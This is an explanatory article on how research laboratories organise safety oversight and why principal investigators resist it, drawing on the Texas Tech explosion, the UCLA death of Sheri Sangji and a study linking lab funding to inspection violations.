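# Principal investigator autonomy and resistance to safety oversight in exploratory research

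## How is safety organised in a research laboratory, and how does that differ from a refinery or an airline?

A principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who heads a laboratory, wins its grants, chooses its projects and supervises its staff. In a university, the PI also makes most day-to-day safety decisions, such as who wears goggles, how much explosive a student may make and whether anyone writes down the procedure. Universities employ safety staff and governments regulate laboratories, but neither supervises daily work closely, and many scientists have resisted both. Refineries and airlines rely on written procedures, inspections and a chain of command, which their staff generally treat as part of the job.

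A research laboratory differs from a refinery or an airline partly in the work it does. In exploratory research, procedures change often and nobody knows the outcome in advance. Operational activity, such as refining crude oil or flying an airliner between two cities, repeats a settled procedure to produce a known output. The workplaces also differ in who may give orders to whom. The question of how to organise safety now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable in existence, since much of their work is also called research.

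### Who works in a laboratory, and who answers to whom

A typical chemistry laboratory has a PI, some graduate students, a few postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work on short contracts) and perhaps a technician. *Safe Science* (2014), a National Research Council committee study of safety in American academic chemistry, reports that most laboratory members are graduate students in their first full-time research laboratory and that turnover is high. Each member may work on a different project with different hazards. The PI spends much of the week raising and administering money, so senior students and postdocs run the laboratory and manage its safety, often without training or clear authority over the others. In a new or interdisciplinary field, the PI may not know how to carry out the latest procedures.

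The PI can instruct everyone in the laboratory. Students and postdocs depend on the PI's grants for their pay and on the PI's projects for their degrees and publications. Instructing the PI is harder. On paper, the PI reports to a department chair, who reports to a dean, and above the dean are a provost (the chief academic officer) and a president. But the PI brings in research money from outside, and chairs are mostly colleagues who hold the post for three to five years and then return to their own laboratories, so they have good reason to avoid a quarrel. The National Research Council's committee compared the PI to the owner of a small business and the university's leaders to a mayor or city manager. A city inspects shops, sometimes fines them and very occasionally closes one, but the mayor does not tell shopkeepers how to run them safely.

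Other bodies have a partial say in laboratory safety. The environmental health and safety (EHS) office inspects laboratories, provides training and advises on hazards. Committees must approve some kinds of experiment in advance, including work on human subjects and animals. Work with engineered genetic material needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Funders can attach conditions to a grant, but the committee found that most ask for evidence that the institution has a safety programme, not for details of the project's risks.

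A hazard can escape all of these, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2011 case study *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* shows. Texas Tech had joined a programme, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, to study explosives that might become a security threat. The agreements required a committee's approval before any work on human subjects, animals or recombinant DNA, but not before making explosives. The two PIs had set a limit of 100 milligrams but passed it on by word of mouth, and none of the students interviewed knew of it as a strict limit. In January 2010 two students wanted enough of a nickel compound for a full set of tests, and they set out to make about 10 grams at once instead of several small batches. They did not ask the PIs, and no written rule of the laboratory, the department or the university required them to. The compound detonated while the more senior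 student was stirring it in a mortar with his goggles off, and he lost three fingers.

### How a refinery handles a change

A refinery would have treated that hundredfold increase as a process change, and someone other than the person making it would have had to sign off on it.

A refinery maintenance crew that wants to weld a new bracket onto a pipe cannot begin on its own judgement, because welding near hydrocarbons can start a fire. Someone must first isolate the pipe, test the air for flammable gas and post a person with an extinguisher. The unit's supervisor then issues a hot-work permit, which covers one job in one place for a limited time. If the bracket changes the plant's design, the job also goes through a process called management of change, in which an engineer works out how the change could affect the rest of the unit, and the operators get a revised procedure before they restart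 it. If a spark catches some rags and the crew stamps them out, the crew still reports it, because the next fire may be bigger. Responsibility for safety runs down the line of management, so the supervisor who orders the weld is responsible for doing it safely, and the safety department has an advisory role.

Airlines organise safety in a similar way. Crews follow checklists, an authorised mechanic signs off each repair, and confidential schemes collect reports of errors that hurt nobody.

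Much of industrial safety practice relies on repetition. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that refineries and chemical plants often make a limited number of products within well-defined operating limits. By then, the chemical industry had used formal hazard evaluations for more than thirty years. One industry handbook describes twelve methods in 550 pages, with worked examples. The Board's investigators found no comparable guidance for university laboratories and doubted that the industrial guidance would transfer without modification. They recommended that the American Chemical Society write guidance for laboratories.

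Another advantage of refineries is that safety instructions travel down the same chain of command that directs production. Nobody orders a professor to make a particular molecule, so safety instructions in a university laboratory tend to come separately, from someone with no other role in the laboratory's work.

### Two organisations in one university

Silbey and Huising (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, describe the university as two structures. Professors govern the academic side collectively, through discussion and consent, while the administrative side is an ordinary bureaucracy with specialised offices and a chain of command. Safety staff belong to the administrative side. They can report a professor's laboratory to their own superiors, but the professor does not answer to those superiors, and in some universities the two lines of authority meet only at the president.

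Small safety programmes began in building maintenance, dining halls, student residences and jobs that involve lifting, where most injuries happened and still happen. EHS offices therefore often grew up under facilities, finance or risk management. By 2014, according to the National Research Council, a small but growing number of universities had moved them under the senior officer for research, a change the council's committee favoured.

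Professors defend the separateness of their side by appealing to academic freedom, which usually means scholars' freedom to choose what they study, teach and publish without interference from politicians or employers. Scientists often interpret it more broadly. In a Russell Sage Foundation interview, *The Clash of Professional Autonomy and Regulatory Compliance*, Susan Silbey explained that academics resist instructions and insist that academic freedom also means making spaces for discovery. The National Research Council reported that some PIs regard an outsider's inspection, or even an established safety procedure, as a violation of their academic freedom. Silbey and Huising write that this freedom looks to regulators like "mismanagement, if not anarchy".

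Sociologists use a more neutral term, loose coupling, for an organisation whose policy and practice are only weakly connected. A rule that the president signs may change little at the bench. Loose coupling lets each laboratory adapt to its own conditions and keeps a breakdown in one from damaging the whole, but it is very hard to inspect. Federal environmental inspectors who visited a private research university, which Silbey and Huising call Eastern University, recorded more than 3,000 violations and regarded all but one as minor. They were more troubled that practice varied from laboratory to laboratory and that they could not work out who was responsible for what. One laboratory or department was a model of good practice. Another had no accidents or spills but could not show what it did to prevent them, so an inspector could not tell whether it was careful or merely lucky.

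### What the law asks of a laboratory

The main US rule gives institutions considerable discretion. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, at first controlled dangerous chemicals through exposure limits and rules for particular substances. These suited factories, where workers handled large quantities in repetitive processes. Laboratories use small amounts of many chemicals and change their procedures often, and the American Chemical Society helped to establish that they needed different rules. The resulting Laboratory Standard, OSHA's *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories; Chemical Hygiene Plan* (1990), requires laboratories to keep exposures at or below the legal limits but lets each employer decide how.

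A laboratory employer sets out its safety arrangements in a written chemical hygiene plan. Under the standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the plan must include operating procedures for work with hazardous chemicals, criteria for choosing protective measures, arrangements for training and medical examinations, and the name of a chemical hygiene officer. It must also state which operations need advance approval, but the standard leaves that choice to the institution. The employer must review the plan at least once a year. One provision is plainly meant for discovery and requires the employer to assume that an experimental by-product of unknown composition is hazardous.

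The standard has gaps, and two of them affected Texas Tech. It deals chiefly with harm to health from exposure, and covers explosions and fires only by requiring that staff learn about them. Texas Tech had modelled its plan on the standard, so the plan called for written procedures for substances that cause cancer but not for substances that explode. The university had also adopted the plan voluntarily, because federal OSHA rules do not bind state universities and Texas, unlike some states, had not extended workplace safety law to public employees. A third gap is that the standard protects "employees", which on its wording leaves out students whom the university does not employ.

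The binding parts of OSHA's laboratory standard don't mention the PI. They place the duty on the employer, and only an advisory appendix gives the PI "overall responsibility for chemical hygiene in the laboratory". After the Texas Tech explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA for a bulletin on physical hazards, but OSHA revised the appendix instead. A PI can still be charged personally under state law. Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, died of burns after a chemical that ignites in air caught fire. She had not been wearing a lab coat. According to Silbey and Huising, the university's safety staff had already told her PI, Patrick Harran, that people in his laboratory were working without lab coats. In 2011 prosecutors charged both Harran and the university's regents. They dropped the charges against the regents once the university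 accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory. The case against Harran ended in 2014 with a deferred prosecution agreement and no conviction.

British law imposes a broader duty. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 applies to public universities and factories alike, and it protects students as well as staff. The regulations on hazardous substances require employers to assess the risk before starting any work that could expose staff to such a substance. The institution still largely decides which precautions to take.

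### A diagnosis of unclear roles

*Safe Science* examines whether the idea of safety culture, which airlines, hospitals and manufacturers had adopted, could help university chemists. Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats hazards when no one is checking. The National Research Council also defines it more simply as how much safety matters in an organisation relative to its other priorities.

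The committee found that people in universities disagreed about who was responsible for safety. Senior administrators expected the EHS office to oversee every hazard on campus. Some professors and EHS staff saw the office as a stand-in for the government inspector, while others thought its job was to help researchers comply. Students' only contact with safety was often someone from EHS asking about shoes and goggles, so they could reasonably conclude that safety was that person's job. Some PIs also held EHS responsible, or their own students and postdocs. No EHS office can know the technical detail of every project on a campus, and when its staff could not answer a specific question, researchers lost respect for them. Department chairs' written duties seldom included safety. The committee could not establish whether universities considered safety when deciding on promotion and tenure (a professor's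 permanent post).

This picture is plausible and fits what the investigators found at Texas Tech, but it is based on the judgement of experienced people, not on measurement. The committee heard from researchers, visited laboratories, read studies of other industries and drew on its members' knowledge. It hedged many of its statements with "it appears". It also wrote that in industrial research everyone from the chief executive to the hourly worker understands why safety matters. That contrast, which is favourable to industry, rests on the same sort of evidence, and two chemical companies were among the sponsors.

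Clearer roles would solve only part of the problem, because a PI can know who is responsible and still object to the inspection. Observers have offered several reasons. Experiments may be too new for standard procedures to fit them. PIs may have enough standing to ignore rules that bind other people, while the safety officers and committees who check them have too little. Students and postdocs may see a danger and keep quiet because their careers depend on the PI. Competition for credit may make a delay seem worse than a risk. Scientists may also be right, at least sometimes, that oversight burdens free inquiry without making anyone safer.

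## Why do standard procedures fit new experiments badly?

A written procedure records what people learned from doing a job before. A chemist making a compound for the first time has no earlier run to learn from, and may change the solvent, temperature or quantity the next week. This is a reasonable objection to borrowing procedures from a refinery, but a weaker objection to having any procedure at all, as the explosion at Texas Tech shows.

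### What a checklist needs

After that explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board requested guidance, which the American Chemical Society published as *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015). Its model of a good checklist comes from intensive care, where Peter Pronovost reduced placing a line into a patient to five critical steps. Nurses could halt the procedure if a doctor skipped a step, and hospital administrators backed them.

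This works because hospital staff place such lines repeatedly. They know the steps and the main danger, which is infection, and the equipment barely changes from one patient to the next. These conditions can all fail in a laboratory that changes its procedure weekly. If an extraction fails on Tuesday, the researchers may try a different solvent on Wednesday, and the list no longer describes what they are doing. The new solvent may bring a hazard that the list's writers never considered. Someone may also have borrowed or modified the pump.

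An out-of-date checklist can also mislead. The American Chemical Society warns that people tend to answer only the questions on the list, so they can mistake a completed form for a completed hazard assessment. In a chart reproduced by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the chemical industry's own handbook recommends checklists for routine operation and even for plant modifications, but not for research and development.

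A checklist copes better with change if it covers types of hazard, such as explosive or acutely toxic materials, because it can stay the same while the experiments change. However, it only identifies which tasks need a fuller assessment, which the researcher must then do.

### Three ways for an experiment to be new

Chemists use "new" for at least three situations, and they call for different precautions.

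Sometimes a known hazard turns up in a new combination. The American Chemical Society describes a glove box (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) in which someone replaced a non-flammable hydrogen mixture with pure hydrogen, and an explosion followed. In another example, researchers moved a plastic drying column from one gas line to another at much higher pressure without checking that the column could withstand it. In *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), the National Research Council tells researchers to read the safety data sheet for any chemical they do not know from experience, but someone who has used the dilute gas for years may think of hydrogen as familiar.

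Standard procedures can also fit badly when a known process moves to a new scale. A few millilitres of benzene make a small fire, and a researcher can manage the risk by keeping the work area tidy and away from heat. Pouring benzene from a 55-gallon drum calls for grounding, spark protection and more ventilation. Doubling the width and height of a flask gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface for losing heat, so a reaction that gives off heat may stay cool in a small flask but run away in a large one.

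The remaining case is the unknown hazard, such as a compound nobody has made before. It has no safety data sheet, and the literature covers only similar compounds. The sensible course is to assume the worst, make very little and test it.

### Four methods for work that keeps changing

Job hazard analysis is the closest of the four to an ordinary written procedure. The people who will do the work first look up accidents and near misses in similar experiments. Then they split the job into steps and, for each one, list what could go wrong, rate the risk and write down a precaution. The supervisor comments and signs. In the American Chemical Society's worked example, a researcher has to neutralise 350 millilitres of an acidic solution in a volumetric flask. The researcher plans to move the solution to a beaker in an ice bath, add the base slowly and watch the thermometer. If the heat gets out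 of control, the researcher will lower the front of the fume hood, leave the room and tell the PI. The supervisor adds a warning never to neutralise anything in the flask, because its narrow neck traps heat and gas.

Much of the method's value comes from that comment, because it puts the plan in front of an experienced person before the work starts. The method suits known hazards in known steps. It misses anything that happens in a step the writer left out, and the ratings depend on who makes them. A first-year student may honestly give a low rating to a risk that would alarm the PI.

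What-if analysis focuses on deviations from the plan. The researcher who knows the experiment best walks a few colleagues through it, ideally with a diagram of the equipment. At each step, the group asks what would happen if something failed. For a flammable liquid on a stirring hotplate, they might ask what happens if the stirrer stops. Part of the liquid could overheat and the vessel could fail, so they recommend a temperature sensor that cuts the power. They judge how likely and how serious each failure is, and assign someone the follow-up work.

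The American Chemical Society suggests borrowing from the hazard and operability study, an industrial method, to keep people from overlooking questions. The method pairs words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and time. Pairing "more" with "quantity", for example, prompts people to ask what happens if someone makes too much. Newcomers can be useful in these meetings because they have not yet learned to take the apparatus for granted. What-if analysis is one of the few methods the industrial handbook does recommend for research, but it depends on someone present knowing enough to ask the right question, so it is weakest where the hazard is unknown.

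Control banding is much quicker. It sorts laboratories or processes into a few bands and gives each band a standard set of precautions. The society proposes four levels, ranging from work no more hazardous than using household chemicals to work with explosives, substances that ignite in air or novel hazards. Written procedures must be reviewed by colleagues at level 3, which covers a typical research laboratory, and by a supervisor at level 4. Banding gives people reasonable precautions even when safety data are missing, but the society does not regard it as enough for unusual or very hazardous tasks. A laboratory can also drift into a higher band over several months without anyone noticing. Level 4 has no upper limit, so it includes both a tenth of a gram of explosive and 10 grams, and the PI has to set a limit on quantity separately.

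Management of change, the refinery's way of checking modifications, is the hardest procedure to transfer to a laboratory. Before changing an experiment, researchers compare the change with the existing hazard assessment and redo the assessment if it no longer covers the work. But a laboratory may not have a settled design to compare with, as a refinery does. The society's list of changes worth noticing includes a new solvent, an older bottle of reagent, a move to another room, the loss of an experienced colleague and a tired researcher. Requiring a signature for each of these would make routine work impractical. If researchers decide for themselves which changes matter, the review depends on their spotting the danger, and the National Research Council found that even experienced students may not know how to reassess a risk when a key parameter changes.

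The society partly addresses this problem by setting thresholds in advance and naming who can authorise work beyond them. This works well for scale-up, because a researcher can compare the amount with a limit, but it helps much less with trace contamination that nobody suspects.

### The Texas Tech scale-up

The two students at Texas Tech were working on a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate, an explosive. The project was partly meant to make compounds that might prove explosive, and the students needed a sample of this one to measure its sensitivity. They therefore had to choose a quantity before they had the measurements they needed to judge how much was safe.

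The PIs' limit was 100 milligrams, but the students whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. For about a month the pair made batches of 50 to 300 milligrams, some of them over the PIs' limit. The figure of 10 grams for the final batch is the amount they aimed to make, because nobody weighed the product.

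Accounts differ on what the students had been told. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) reported that their adviser had told them to make no more than 100 milligrams. The investigators met no student who knew of a strict limit, but found that the PIs had told some students about the limit and expected senior ones to pass it on. Both accounts could be accurate, since a student can hear a number and take it as advice. There was no written limit that the students could have checked beforehand or that could have settled the question afterwards.

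The students had a practical reason to scale up. One heating test needed 2 milligrams and another about 20. A third test, in which a hammer falls on the sample, used 15 to 20 milligrams per drop and required several drops from different heights. A 100-milligram batch would have covered the two heating tests and three to five hammer drops. The students also worried that separate batches would differ. But even fifty drops would have used only about 1 gram.

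They had also found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent, and assumed the same would be true of a larger amount. No one checked this with a hazard assessment. The product came out in clumps, so the senior student put about half of it into a mortar with hexane to break them up. The slides for the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech Laboratory Explosion* give the amount as about 5 grams. It detonated as he stirred it again.

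A written scale-up rule would have required a review well before that. If the rule had used the PIs' own limit of 100 milligrams, the first batch above it would have triggered the review, perhaps weeks before the explosion. Even a threshold of 300 milligrams, the most the students thought acceptable, would have required a review when they decided to make 10 grams, before they mixed anything. A reviewer could then have asked why the tests needed so much, whether wetting protected grams as well as milligrams, and how long the powder would stay wet, since hexane evaporates quickly.

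The laboratory had already had a warning about three years earlier, when another student in the same research groups confused units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The PI discovered the mistake at a group meeting after asking how much there was, and immediately divided the material into smaller portions. The student later injured in 2010 saw this happen, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups or wrote a rule in response. The incident also shows that thresholds only work if people know how much they are making.

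After the explosion, a safety review board for the whole research programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams. It followed Navy guidelines, under which that amount could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech PIs chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. Careful people chose limits that differed by a factor of ten, which suggests that the exact number mattered less than writing one down and requiring people to ask before exceeding it.

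### Does novelty excuse the absence of a procedure?

Very little of what went wrong at Texas Tech was new. The compound was unfamiliar, but weighing a product, wearing goggles near an explosive and telling a supervisor about a hundredfold scale-up are routine. Most experiments also consist largely of routine work. A chemist making a molecule for the first time may still spend the day pouring solvents, heating flasks and connecting gas cylinders. Standard procedures can cover that work, and scientists can write their own for techniques specific to their laboratory.

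A lab can have a standard rule for when to ask for a review, even when the experiment is new. At Texas Tech, students could increase a quantity or vary a temperature without permission if they considered the change small. The PIs relied on students to recognise when they needed advice, which is difficult for someone who has never worked with explosives. The weekly group meetings dealt mainly with results. Asking at each meeting what everyone planned to make next, and how much, would have taken a few minutes and required no knowledge of the compound.

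A rule can allow exceptions. The Department of Energy's explosives manual, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited as an example, lets contractors ask in writing for an exemption from a mandatory requirement. The request must explain how the contractors will control the added risk, and an experienced engineer reviews it.

Scientists who say their work is too new for standard procedures have a point about who should review it. A safety officer is unlikely to know how a new perchlorate behaves, and the Board's investigators recommended audits by people with a similar research background. The American Chemical Society also concedes that workers will ignore an analysis that is too general or too restrictive. No method will reveal a hazard that none of the reviewers can imagine. But that is a reason to start with a smaller amount and more shielding, and a procedure can require this, for example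 by limiting researchers to 50 milligrams of a new compound until they have tested it.

### How good is the evidence that hazard assessment prevents accidents?

The evidence that hazard analysis reduces laboratory accidents is thin. The American Chemical Society states that job hazard analysis will ultimately lead to fewer injuries and illnesses, but it gives no accident figures to support this. For what-if analysis, it suggests measuring success by the hazards a review finds, by whether people understand their precautions better, and by studying any accidents that still occur. The first two measures are useful, but a laboratory could do well on both without having fewer accidents.

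The Texas Tech investigation gives a believable account of how an assessment would have helped, but it is only one case, and the investigators knew how it ended. They wrote that introducing written procedures after the 30-gram mistake might have made the later explosion less likely. They also thought that the university's general safety class, which the injured student had not taken, would probably not have prevented it. Both conclusions are judgements rather than measurements, but they favour assessing the particular experiment over teaching everyone the same rules.

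In 2011 the United States had no national system for reporting accidents and near misses in university laboratories, so the obvious test, counting accidents, could not be done reliably. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 incidents since 2001 but could not know how many it had missed. Even the Board's own follow-up relied on documents. According to its *Status Change Summary* (2015), the Board closed its recommendation on Texas Tech's chemical hygiene plan because the university had revised the plan and introduced related training.

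Industry has used formal hazard assessment for decades, but equipment, regulation and management at chemical plants also changed over that time, so it is hard to tell from their record what effect hazard assessment had. Comparing university laboratories that use it with those that don't would be difficult even with good accident counts, because laboratories that adopt it voluntarily were probably already more careful.

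## Do powerful lab heads break more safety rules?

A lab coat protects its wearer equally well in a new reaction and an old one, so novelty does not explain why a researcher isn't wearing one. Many people suspect that successful professors can ignore safety rules without serious consequences. A writer in Slate (2009) argued that safety offices have little power over professors who bring in millions of dollars.

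It is hard to test whether powerful lab heads break more safety rules because nobody systematically tracks violations across universities, as Undark's *Warning* (2016) reported. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) instead used one university's inspection records.

### What the inspectors counted

The university is a major research institution in the eastern United States. It had recently set up an EHS management system, with its own roles, rules, inspections and records for meeting safety and environmental law. Each department had a coordinator who oversaw its laboratories, and inspectors visited twice a year. Someone in each laboratory, usually a student or the lab manager, was also meant to check it every week. After each inspection, the PI received the findings and instructions to fix any problems.

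From 2006 to 2010 the coordinators recorded 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories across nine departments, or about 6.6 per laboratory per year. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and every coordinator used the same form, so a rise in a laboratory's count did not come from a stricter new inspector.

Basbug and colleagues distinguished status from power. Status is a person's standing and the deference that comes with it. They used tenure to represent status; 182 of the laboratories had tenured PIs and 54 did not. Power is the ability to get one's way. They measured it by the research funds a PI managed each year, because universities depend on that money and tend not to interfere with the people who bring it in. They also drew on psychology experiments in which powerful people focused on their own goals and ignored whatever seemed irrelevant to them, as an inspection report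 might well seem to a PI with papers to write.

One could also reasonably predict the opposite, since untenured professors might skip safety work under pressure to publish, while tenure might give senior professors time for it. Basbug and colleagues considered this but expected tenure to relieve little of that pressure at such a competitive university.

### Tenure or money?

They compared laboratories using regression, which estimates how violations differ with tenure or funding among laboratories that are otherwise alike in the respects measured.

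| What the comparison took into account | Extra violations if the PI had tenure | Extra violations per unit of logged funding | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure only | 2.3 | not included | 236 |
| Also the PI's background, publications, laboratory size, department and year | 2.9 | not included | 170 |
| Also funding | −0.8 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.66 | 153 |
| Also how often others cited the PI's work | −2.1 (not distinguishable from zero) | 1.22 | 55 |
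| Each laboratory compared with itself in other years | not included | 0.80 (p < 0.10) | 181 |

An extra 2.9 violations is a lot when the average is 6.6. But laboratories with tenured PIs varied greatly, and tenure alone accounted for only about 2% of the differences between laboratories.

Basbug and colleagues used the logarithm of funding, which treats every doubling as the same step, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. They don't give the base, but their average of 13.44 corresponds to about $690,000 a year, a believable research budget, if the logarithm is natural, and to more than $27 trillion if it is base 10. They must therefore have used the natural logarithm.

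A laboratory with twice the funding of an otherwise similar one had, on average, about 0.46 more violations a year, or roughly one more every two years. This is because doubling the funding adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm, and 0.693 times 0.66 is about 0.46. A laboratory with ten times the funding had about 1.5 more violations a year. The estimate for doubling is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no extra violations to about 0.9 a year.

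Adding funding to the analysis also removed the tenure effect, but tenured professors' greater funding doesn't seem to fully explain that effect. Judging by the published correlations, tenured PIs had roughly four times the funding of untenured ones. At 0.66 violations per unit of logged funding, that would account for about 0.9 extra violations, well short of 2.9. The analysis with funding also covered 17 fewer laboratories, and Basbug and colleagues don't report the tenure difference for the remaining 153 before adjusting for funding. The adjusted estimate is so imprecise that tenured PIs could have had anything from nearly six fewer violations to four more. The study therefore gives some evidence about funding but doesn't establish whether tenure has a separate effect, although its discussion presents both as findings.

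Comparing each laboratory with itself over time is a stricter test because it controls for anything about the laboratory that stays the same, such as the PI's temperament. Violations still tended to rise in years when funding rose. But if funding made no difference, an association that strong would turn up by chance 5% to 10% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. Basbug and colleagues called the result marginally significant but declared their hypothesis confirmed, which overstates the evidence.

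The pattern was clearer when laboratories were sorted into funding bands. A laboratory had about 5.6 more violations in years when it was in the top 5% for funding than in years when it was below the median. Years when it was just above the median showed no clear difference. Violations may therefore be concentrated in a few very well-funded laboratories rather than rising steadily with funding. However, only laboratories that changed bands contribute to this comparison, and the top 5% of 181 laboratories is about nine.

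### Do richer laboratories simply have more to inspect?

A PI who wins a large grant may buy more gas cylinders, fill more rooms and produce more chemical waste. An inspector will usually find more problems in ten rooms than in two, even if the people in them are equally careful.

Basbug and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for the number of people in the laboratory and the number of papers it published. Ten more people were associated with about 0.2 more violations, a difference that could not be distinguished statistically from zero. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that larger laboratories have more violations just because they have more people.

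But counts of people and papers are poor measures of what an inspector checks, and the study had no count of rooms, fume hoods or chemicals. An inspector may find less to record among thirty researchers who work mostly at computers than among five chemists with hundreds of bottles. Controlling for department helps, but two laboratories in one department can still differ greatly. Comparing a laboratory with itself over time doesn't solve the problem, because it can buy new equipment in the same year as a new grant, and that comparison also left out laboratory size.

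It would also have helped to measure violations per room or fume hood, and the share of findings that a laboratory had still not fixed by the next inspection. The second measure would test the power explanation more directly, because that explanation concerns PIs who ignore reports. A yearly total can't distinguish one unlabelled bottle left on the shelf for three years from a new unlabelled bottle each year.

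The totals also give every violation the same weight. An untidy bench counts as much as a faulty fume hood, so a well-funded laboratory could have more violations without being more dangerous. Basbug and colleagues did not compare the records with injuries. They acknowledge that they studied one university in the early years of its inspection system, and that private research firms might be different.

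Lab size probably explains part of the funding effect, but it is a less convincing explanation for the behaviour that the university's safety staff described in interviews.

### Why PIs leave inspection reports unanswered

Basbug and colleagues conducted 105 interviews with department coordinators and central safety staff. Some took place during the inspection years and others between 2017 and 2019, after the pattern in the records had emerged. They did not interview the PIs for this study, so the accounts of PIs come from inspectors whose jobs those PIs had often made harder.

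One explanation was that well-funded PIs spent much of their time with funders and outside audiences and saw little of the daily work. Some also had the money to expand their laboratories until they were crowded and had more people than the PI could supervise. These PIs then delegated safety to someone with less authority. One coordinator described a professor with a prestigious chair as "sort of untouchable". The professor left her laboratory to a manager, who put safety training at the bottom of his list and told the coordinator it wasn't going to happen.

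In the worst laboratory that another coordinator dealt with, inspectors had recorded the same problems for several years. The coordinator would go through the list with the laboratory's safety representative, come back a few weeks later and find nothing done. Eventually the department's safety committee intervened. The PI said he had kept getting the findings but hadn't thought they were important. He became more cooperative once the staff explained the reasons behind the rules, though they still had to prod him.

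Rank made some of these exchanges worse. A non-faculty coordinator emailed his findings to a PI under his own name, and the response amounted to "Who is this guy". Another PI sent a long, hostile email denying that his laboratory had the problems.

Basbug and colleagues sorted the responses into denying, disputing and delegating. PIs who denied did not accept that the rule had anything to do with safety. Those who disputed accepted the rule but not the finding, and might argue that the waste containers weren't very full or that the experiment didn't need a lab coat. Those who delegated accepted the finding and left a student or technician to fix the problem. Delegation is often sensible, since the head of a large laboratory isn't expected to label every bottle, but it fails if the PI never asks whether anyone did the work.

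Some of this looks more like inattention than defiance. One department head had repeatedly failed to complete his online safety training, so the coordinator made an appointment and sat beside him for two hours while he did it. He commented throughout, learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. He was evidently willing to think about safety once someone had his attention. A coordinator could not do this for every professor, but Basbug and colleagues report that only a small part of the faculty persistently resisted. These professors had little reason to fear the university's final sanction, because it had never closed a laboratory for safety violations.

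### An uncorrected finding at UCLA

Basbug and colleagues open their study with the death of Sheri Sangji at the University of California, Los Angeles. Her PI, Patrick Harran, fits their description of a powerful scientist. According to Baudendistel's *Investigation Report* (2009) for Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, Harran arrived in July 2008 with tenure, a named chair and $3.2 million to set up his laboratory. He had about seven paid researchers in temporary rooms and expected to have more than twenty once the permanent ones were ready.

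On 30 October 2008 a university safety officer, Michael Wheatley, inspected the temporary rooms with one of Harran's graduate students. He found people working without eye protection, gloves or lab coats, and too much flammable solvent outside the proper cabinets.

Emails between Wheatley and Harran (2008) show that Wheatley sent Harran the report on 5 November and asked to meet within a few days. A week later Harran asked if they could wait until he had moved upstairs, since the current laboratories were "overcrowded and disorganized". Wheatley replied the next day that this should be no problem. On 29 December, before the move, the syringe that Sangji was using came apart and the chemical in it caught fire. The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized* reported that the laboratory had still not fixed most of the nearly dozen problems found in the October inspection.

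Crowding and delegation both contributed. Harran had hired Sangji in October, and on the day of the fire she was working unsupervised, at three times the scale of her first attempt at the reaction. Harran told investigators that a postdoc had trained her, but Harran had never checked. The postdoc could not remember giving her any formal training and did not think he had ever read the manufacturer's instructions for handling the chemical.

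Absence is a weaker explanation, because Baudendistel found that Harran generally visited the fourth-floor laboratories three or four times a day. His researchers said he knew that people there worked without lab coats. Harran said that he encouraged coats and had always seen Sangji wearing one.

The case also supports the power explanation less than it first appears to. UCLA's safety staff knew that researchers in virtually all the university's laboratories routinely worked without lab coats, and regarded this as "part of the culture". If researchers under less eminent professors also worked without them, Harran's rank can't explain why his did. The university didn't require any PI to take safety training before running a laboratory. Wheatley agreed to the delay at the first polite request, so Harran never had to use whatever influence he had. Perhaps the safety office was deferring to an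 expensive new recruit, or would have agreed to the same request from anyone.

### What happened to the university and the professor

Cal/OSHA issued four citations in May 2009, with penalties totalling $31,875. One citation, which referred to the October inspection, was for failing to correct unsafe conditions in time. UCLA first said it would not contest the findings but then appealed, claiming that it had corrected many of the failures before the fire without documenting it, the Daily Bruin (2009) reported. The Regents, the university's governing board, eventually paid in full. After another inspection in August 2009, Cal/OSHA proposed a further $67,720 for alleged violations that included poor training and missing protective clothing. UCLA contested the proposed penalty, which was more than twice the one for the fatal fire, according to the Daily Bruin (2010).

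Cal/OSHA's first investigation did not conclude that anyone had broken the rules intentionally, but Baudendistel's did. In a passage that the Daily Bruin (2012) later published, he wrote that Harran "simply disregarded the open and obvious dangers". In December 2011 prosecutors charged the Regents with three felony counts: wilfully failing to train Sangji, to maintain an effective injury-prevention programme, and to require suitable clothing. Harran eventually faced four counts, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018), which described the case as probably the first US prosecution over an accident in an academic laboratory.

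The Regents settled in July 2012, agreeing in the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement* to endow a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name. Prosecutors dropped the charges partly because the whole University of California could have lost funding and licences after a conviction, harming many thousands of students and employees. A small employer would probably not have had this kind of protection.

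The agreement also limited what PIs could do in the university's chemistry and biochemistry laboratories for the next four years. New PIs had to complete safety training before they could run a laboratory. Researchers using the most dangerous chemicals needed a new review before scaling up a reaction beyond what the written procedure covered. Anyone without the required protective equipment had to leave until they had it. At UCLA, the safety office had to halt any activity that could imminently cause serious injury, so a safety officer who found such a danger could no longer agree to wait until the professor had moved upstairs.

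Harran's own case lasted longer. Under his deferred prosecution agreement of June 2014, prosecutors would drop the charges after five years if he met conditions that included 800 hours of community service and teaching summer chemistry to students preparing for college. UCLA noted in a statement that he had not pleaded guilty. In court he acknowledged that he had been Sangji's direct supervisor and was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel", according to the prosecutors' statement quoted by Fox News.

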